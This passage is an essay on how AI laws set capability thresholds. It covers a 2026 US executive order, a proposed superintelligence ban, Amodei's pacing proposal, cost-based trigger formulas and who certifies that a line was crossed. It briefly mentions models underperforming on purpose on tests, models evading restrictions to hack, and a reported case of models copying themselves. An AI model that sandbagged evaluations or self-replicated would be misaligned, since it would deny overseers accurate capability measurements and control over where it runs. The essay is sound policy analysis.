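In June 2026 the US government chose a capability trigger instead. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* instructs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers who take part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

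Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, because a developer can't train a model to fall just short on questions it has never seen. But secrecy also reduces legal certainty. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that a company could underestimate its model and release it in breach of its voluntary commitment. Participants can reduce this risk by asking the government about a model during development.

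That arrangement is tolerable for a voluntary scheme, but it would be much harder to defend if a mistake led to a fine. The benchmark also covers only cyber skill, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model under this order.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar goes much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently prohibit "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. A system counts as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, if someone could easily modify it so that they did, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders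 could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The part about human performance sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Bostrom's superintelligence far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, while a system could meet this definition by equalling people in many fields. That is closer to most definitions of AGI, and like them, the summary doesn't specify which humans, how many domains or what tools the humans may use. Chen and his colleagues argued in *Nature* that existing models already have human-level intelligence, so a prosecutor could cite scientists who think current systems meet the definition, and the defence could cite just as many who disagree.

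The part about disempowerment is much closer to what the sponsors fear, and it doesn't depend on resemblance to people. But it is hard to measure because nobody can run the complete test. Officials would have to infer the ability from skills they can test separately, such as planning, hacking and persuasion.

The bill tries to catch danger earlier by targeting any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

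Reason argues that the ban would therefore outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. "Automate" has no obvious minimum, whereas "greatly accelerate" at least suggests a quantity that somebody could estimate, as METR did at Anthropic. A court might have to decide whether "automate" covers a model that writes most of a laboratory's code even though its research goes no faster, which was Google DeepMind's situation in October.

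The sponsors may not mind that the bill covers today's leading models, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. A pause can be broad, because a developer can stop work and wait for the agency to rule, but a criminal offence needs a clearer definition. Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That would narrow the subject, but the term would still need a definition, because the present bill uses it once and never defines it.

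### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed another kind of trigger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but his proposed legislation would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

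The waiting period would start with a jump in capability and the use of a model inside the company, so it could apply months before any release. That is an advantage if the main worry is automated AI research. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) cites a warning by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors that when companies have systems that automate AI research, they will first use them internally, where outsiders can't see them. Rules that take effect at release would come too late for such systems.

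Legislators would still have to turn "much stronger" into a measure. If they required a wait after each doubling of METR's time horizon, they would face confidence intervals that have sometimes been wider than a doubling. The horizon has also been doubling about every 110 days, so 90-day waits would take up most of the year. A laboratory might avoid the wait by releasing stronger models in small steps, unless the rule compared each new model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

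### When everything is Super Intelligence

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the US government's name for all AI. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that federal agencies must use the new term in documents such as reports and websites, but the order doesn't change which technologies federal law covers. The term means the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. That statute covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. This includes both spam filters and GPT-6 Astra.

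The White House justified the new name by saying that today's systems far exceed what people first meant by "artificial intelligence". Bello objects that a name for all AI can't also single out the more capable systems that need closer checks. The new name also suggests that AI has already reached a ceiling, although Bengio and others use "superintelligence" for a level that no current system has reached.

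Courts partly answer this objection by applying the definition written into a law, whatever the label, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes its own definition. A government that needs a legal threshold can also base it on another term, as Trump's June order did with "covered frontier model". But most voters and many officials never read the definitions. Someone who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence, and then sees a government website use the same word for existing software, could easily misunderstand what the bill would do.

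Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some federal departments already use both terms on the same web pages. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same, except for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", a distinction Bello also wants to keep. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

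The legal definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. If Congress adopted the term "Super Intelligence" with the current meaning of "AI", the objection would apply to statutes too, and lawmakers would need another word for systems that surpass people.

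### How likely must danger be?

Even a well-worded threshold has to be set at some level, and people who set it rarely know for certain whether a model is dangerous. They can make two mistakes. Restricting a harmless model is a false alarm, with a cost *F*, such as a useful product that arrives late. Leaving a dangerous model alone is a miss, with a cost *M*. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it costs (1 − p) × F on average and leaving it alone costs p × M. Restricting it is the better choice when

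p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the duty should apply once the probability that a model is dangerous reaches 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A regulator who waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would act far too late.

The trigger depends on the duty as well as the danger. If a miss still means a loss of 20 but the duty is only to file a report, a false alarm might mean a loss of 0.02, and the trigger falls to 0.1%. If the duty is to destroy the model, a false alarm might mean a loss of 10, and the trigger rises to 33%. The same evidence can therefore justify an inspection but fall far short of justifying a ban. A list of traits that all lead to the same severe penalty is weak because it doesn't allow for this difference.

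The calculation assumes that the duty prevents the harm. If the duty would prevent only half the harm, acting saves 10 instead of 20 and the trigger rises to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. People will also find it hard to agree on how much harm a miss or an unnecessary duty would do. Someone who thinks a miss could mean human extinction will set *M* so high that almost any suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases will count delay as a serious harm. The formula can't settle that dispute, but it shows which number they disagree about.

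### What an invalid test does

A regulator usually has to use a test to estimate the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the costs are again 1 and 20. A fairly valid test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. An invalid test, which mostly measures something else, flags 60% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones.

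| Policy (invented figures) | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid test | 10 | 90 | 290 |
| Valid test, with a lower threshold | 2 | 180 | 220 |
| Invalid test | 40 | 360 | 1,160 |
| Restrict every model | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Restrict no model | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold on the valid test adds 90 false alarms but prevents eight misses, which is worthwhile here because the added false alarms do less harm than those misses would. The invalid test makes both kinds of error more common, and no choice of threshold can make up for that. It even does worse than restricting every model without testing. Of the 580 models it clears, 40 are dangerous, or about 7%. This is above the 5% trigger, so a regulator who knew this would restrict those models too and could save the cost of testing.

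Some test faults mainly cause one kind of error. Poor elicitation, or a model that underperforms on purpose, leads to more misses. Training on the test questions inflates a model's score and may cause a false alarm. A multiple-choice test of cyber skill can cause both errors, because a model's score may not match its ability to hack.

### Thresholds stated as risks

Capability thresholds are supposed to limit harm, so a regulator could try stating the acceptable harm directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call this a *risk threshold*. For example, a regulator might require that an AI system not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds address what people care about and allow comparison with other risks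 that society accepts.

Aviation regulators already expect aircraft designers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure because they have decades of data on how often parts fail and can test parts to destruction.

Estimates for AI have no comparable track record. To predict how much damage criminals will do with a new model, someone has to guess how many will try, which steps they will find hard and how quickly their targets will respond. An error in any of these guesses affects the estimate. A developer that wants to release its model could also choose the guess that favors release each time without writing anything plainly false.

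Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The hospital example followed this order, turning a tolerable number of attacks a year into a success rate that testers can measure. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, since the public bears much of the risk. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly.

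### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

A developer knows its model best and can test it earliest, so letting it decide is quick and cheap. But it may bear only part of the damage from a miss. Suppose it loses the full 1 unit from a false alarm, because its product is late, but would pay for only 2 of the 20 units of damage from a miss. Its own trigger is then 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, while society's is 5%. Even an honest company acting in its own interest would wait for much stronger evidence than the public would want. Making it liable for more of the damage would bring the two triggers closer.

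An official can have the opposite bias, because newspapers report disasters but seldom report useful products that never appeared. If a regulator feels only a fifth of the loss from a false alarm, its trigger is 0.2 ÷ 20.2, or about 1%. This is some reason to give developers a right of appeal, though there is also reason not to let them decide alone.

Bello describes what can happen when a company writes and applies its own threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could "significantly help" certain people to create and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new model met this threshold on "a very literal reading", but said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. CeSIA, a French non-profit, concluded from companies' practice in general that a standard "that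 each lab can move on its own" does not set a minimum for safety.

Anthropic may have been right that its wording was bad, and it admitted the problem publicly. A government agency with the same rule might also have wanted to change it. But the timing of the change is a problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* holds that a stable public standard needs a threshold fixed beforehand, with later revisions applying only to future results. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is a correction or an excuse.

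The same paper proposes questions to ask about any threshold, whatever its technical quality. They include who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The paper doesn't assume that an interested author must be wrong. It also warns that governments can't remove conflicts of interest just by taking over these roles, because a ministry that wants its national champion to succeed has an interest too. The EU AI Act does fairly well on these questions, since the Commission decides and providers can argue their case. The order of June 2026 names a certifier with no commercial stake in the verdict, but its benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check it.

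The EU's code of practice asks companies to base their risk tiers on what a model can do but, as Bello points out, every company draws up its own tiers. Two developers could therefore follow the code and still take different precautions with equally dangerous models.

An independent certifier needs an agreed test procedure as well as a named capability. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Bello reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. If a law referred only to self-replication, a court would have to choose between these findings. The law would also have to specify what tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make and what counts as a copy.

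Certifiers also need access. METR could assess the speed of Anthropic's research only because the company let METR's staff in. Amodei's proposal for resident evaluators would make such access a legal duty. According to congress.wiki, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up classified third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations", partly to help Congress judge how close AI systems are to superintelligence. Legislators would then have a measurement before they had to choose a threshold.

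The problem is harder for countries that have no leading laboratory. Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello replies that states can't act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that a company has crossed it.

### Matching the trigger to the duty

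The table compares what a legislator can expect from each kind of trigger.

| Need | Imitation | Capability | Impact | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers know in advance whether the duty applies | Hardly, as it depends on the judges | Only after tests, and less so if the tests are secret | No | Yes, before training |
| Measurement before harm | Yes | Yes, if testers bring out the full ability | Usually not | Yes |
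| Resistance to gaming | Poor, since a new prompt can change the result | Fair, with fresh or secret tasks | Fair, though it can be hard to prove the cause | Fair, though distillation gets round it |
| Possible certifier | A panel of judges | A testing body with access to the model | A court or statistics office | An auditor with access to records |
| Revision | New judges and rules as people's expectations change | New tasks, often every year | A new figure, seldom needed | A new figure, often needed |

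Imitation does badly on most of these, but one existing duty comes close to using it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A developer could avoid this duty by making its chatbot unmistakably mechanical, but that wouldn't harm the public because nobody would be fooled.

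Impact is known too late to help decide whether a company may train or release a model, but it is a suitable trigger for duties that begin after something has gone wrong. California's and New York's incident-reporting rules work this way. They apply even if nobody predicted the harm, and the reports give regulators evidence about whether the compute and capability thresholds are set at the right level.
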